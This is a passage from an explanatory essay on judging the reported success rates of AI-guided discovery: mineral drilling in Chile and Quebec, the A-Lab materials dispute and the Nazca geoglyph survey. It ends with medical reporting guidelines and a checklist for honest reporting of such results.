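A proper test needs holes in both high-confidence and low-confidence zones, and more than a few zones in total. Suppose the mine drilled three of each, and three of the six held copper. If the model's confidence scores were meaningless, all three successes would fall in the high-confidence group by chance one time in 20. With four zones of each kind and four successes, that would happen one time in 70.

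Yusufali and Oliveira defend leaving out the low-confidence zones as a way to avoid spending money where the return was likely to be low. That is reasonable for a mine that wants copper, but over time it can cause explorers to miss deposits. In *Overcoming survival bias in targeting mineral deposits of the future*, Yousefi, Nykänen and colleagues (2024) argue that explorers overlook ground with weak signals and then exclude it from further work because nothing there supports their model. They want explorers to test whether such ground is barren, since a deeply buried deposit may give only faint signs.

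The Chilean drilling establishes that three volumes of rock the mine's Kriging model had classified as waste contain high-grade copper, and the drill cores prove this no matter who chose the sites. Like the eight-quarter comparison, the drilling also supports the view that the new model can find ore that Kriging misses. It doesn't show how often the new model is right when the two disagree. To learn that, the mine would have to drill a random sample of all the zones where the models disagree, including those where Kriging predicts copper and the new model predicts waste.

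### Nickel in Quebec

KoBold Metals, an exploration startup, drilled ten holes in northern Quebec in the summer of 2022. In *AI Hunts for Hidden Minerals* (2023), KoBold's founders, Goldman and House, report that eight of the holes hit nickel-sulfide mineralization, a rate they call "easily 10 times better than the industry average" for similarly isolated holes.

A hit here means that the drill hole met nickel sulfide of any grade or thickness. Goldman and House acknowledge later that a mine depends on the finds being as promising as they hope. The company chose every site by combining its models' results with its geologists' judgement. It chose only sites where measurements already suggested a body of rock that conducts electricity, as nickel ore does. The hit rate therefore reflects the combined performance of the models, the geologists and the survey equipment.

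The ten holes are better evidence than the 11 in Chile in one respect, because each was more than a kilometre from the previous one. If they count as independent, the 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from 44 to 97 percent.

The claim of a tenfold improvement is much weaker. It implies that the industry average is 8 percent or less, but Goldman and House give no source for that average. An average over the whole industry would also include companies with worse ground and no helicopter survey. It would be fairer to give other geologists the same measurements and let them choose ten sites in the same area. If they hit nickel sulfide at six, the models would have improved the hit rate by only a third.

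Goldman and House also report that the models had 80 percent lower false-positive and false-negative rates than predictions from ordinary geological maps. They don't say how many rocks they based this on. Their field teams went to the places that looked most promising and to those where the predictions were most uncertain. But false negatives include rocks wrongly rated unpromising with high confidence, and the article doesn't mention sampling in places rated that way. Unless the teams also visited such places, the reported false-negative rate could be too low.

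One prediction in the article was specific enough to be proved wrong. The company expected one hole to reach a conductive body between 130 and 170 metres down, and the drill hit one at 146 metres. This is a good kind of test, but the founders picked this single example, and it concerns conductive rock rather than ore. The predicted depth ranges and actual depths for all ten holes would be much more informative.

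### New materials from a robotic laboratory

The A-Lab in California is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders and uses machine learning to plan experiments and interpret results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent.

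The laboratory attempted every target, so nobody picked only the promising ones after the list was final. But the list came from calculations of which compounds should be stable. The success rate describes those targets, and it can't show how much the calculations helped, because the laboratory didn't try any compounds they rejected.

The dispute that followed was about how the laboratory identified its powders. It measured how each powder scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same positions at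 random. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions, and the two arrangements can produce very similar patterns.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge the concerns about both identification and novelty. The correction also changed the paper's title to refer to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, the correction upholds 36 of 40 reported successes and classifies the other four as inconclusive. It also limits the novelty claim to materials new to the prediction platform.

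The amended account counts 57 targets, so the success rate is 63 percent if all four inconclusive compounds were failures and 70 percent if all four were successes. The rate for making the intended compounds has therefore changed little, although it still relies on the original team's reading of the evidence. The claim of novelty that made the paper famous has changed much more. Critics were largely right about it, since a material that is new to a database may have been in the chemical literature for decades, and the corrected paper no longer supports a count of materials new to science.

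The dispute over the A-Lab's result is easily confused with a related one over GNoME, a Google DeepMind model that predicts crystals. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also discusses a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's predicted crystals were all at once new, credible and useful. Their critique concerns predictions on a computer, while the A-Lab's result concerns powders that a robot made, so a flaw in one claim is not necessarily a flaw in the other.

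### Drawings in the Nazca desert

The Nazca geoglyphs are large figures that people made on the desert floor in Peru, mostly about 2,000 years ago. *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs and sheds light on their purpose* (Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) reported 303 new figures from a six-month field survey, compared with 430 known before.

The survey began with an AI model that searched aerial photographs and suggested 47,410 places to look. Before the fieldwork, archaeologists kept 1,309 of these as promising, or about one in 36. A model like this can still save time, since looking at 36 small images is much quicker than examining a whole desert. But the discoveries depended on the archaeologists as well as the model.

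Of the 303 new figures, the model had individually suggested 178. Another 66 belonged to groups in which it had suggested at least one figure. The field teams found the other 59 without its help, and these are valuable as known misses. Dividing 178 by 303 gives an apparent sensitivity of 59 percent for individual figures. This is probably too high for the region as a whole, because the model's suggestions largely determined where the teams went. To estimate sensitivity across the region, archaeologists could examine a random sample of the photographs in which the model found nothing, and visit anything that looked promising.

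The comparison with earlier discoveries is also rough. Archaeologists took most of a century to find the first 430 figures, but for most of that time they had no detailed aerial photographs of the whole area. A fairer comparison would be with a team that studied the same photographs for the same number of hours without the model. None of this casts doubt on the new figures, which the teams confirmed on the ground.

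### What reporting guidelines require

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting studies of this kind. The main guideline for diagnostic tests is a checklist of 30 items by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), *STARD 2015*. Several items bear directly on partial verification:

- how the researchers found their patients, and whether they took them consecutively, at random or by convenience;
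- whether the people who judged the reference standard knew the result of the test under study;
- how the researchers handled missing and inconclusive results;
- a diagram of how many patients went through each stage, including how many got the reference standard;
- a table of test results against true outcomes, and estimates with confidence intervals.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to tests that use AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out similar requirements for models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome. Researchers should explain how they assessed the outcome, whether the assessors were blind to the predictions, how many people had the outcome, and how they handled missing data. Under these rules, a patient whose outcome nobody checked counts as missing data, even if the model's prediction is the reason nobody checked.

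These guidelines require disclosure but not a sound design, so a study can comply without checking a random sample of unflagged cases or correcting for verification bias. The mining company could comply in full by drilling only its 100 best blocks and reporting that it did so and has no outcomes for the other 9,900. Disclosure still helps, because a reader who sees that nobody drilled an unflagged block will know that a sensitivity of 100 percent has no basis.

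Reviewers of diagnostic studies can judge a study's design with a different tool, QUADAS-2, which Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues published in 2011. They use it to check whether every patient received a reference standard, whether all patients received the same one, and whether the analysis included them all. If any answer is "no", the study's results may be biased, but the answer doesn't show in which direction or by how much.

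### What a report should contain

Outside medicine, a company or laboratory that reports a success rate can cover the same ground with a short list:

- the target population, its size, and the definition of a success;
- the date on which someone outside the team received the predictions, and how many versions of the model the team tried;
- the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and how many of each the team checked;
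- who chose the cases to check, and the selection probabilities or the rule they used;
- the outcome of every check, including those that failed or gave no clear answer;
- the result of the comparison method on the same cases;
- the number of independent units, with a confidence interval based on that number;
- who did the checking, whether they knew the predictions, and who paid.

The core of such a report can fit in three sentences. For the mining company's second property, the first would give the numbers of flagged and unflagged blocks, the second would explain how the company chose which blocks to drill and how many of those held ore, and the third would give the hit rate and the weighted sensitivity with its interval.
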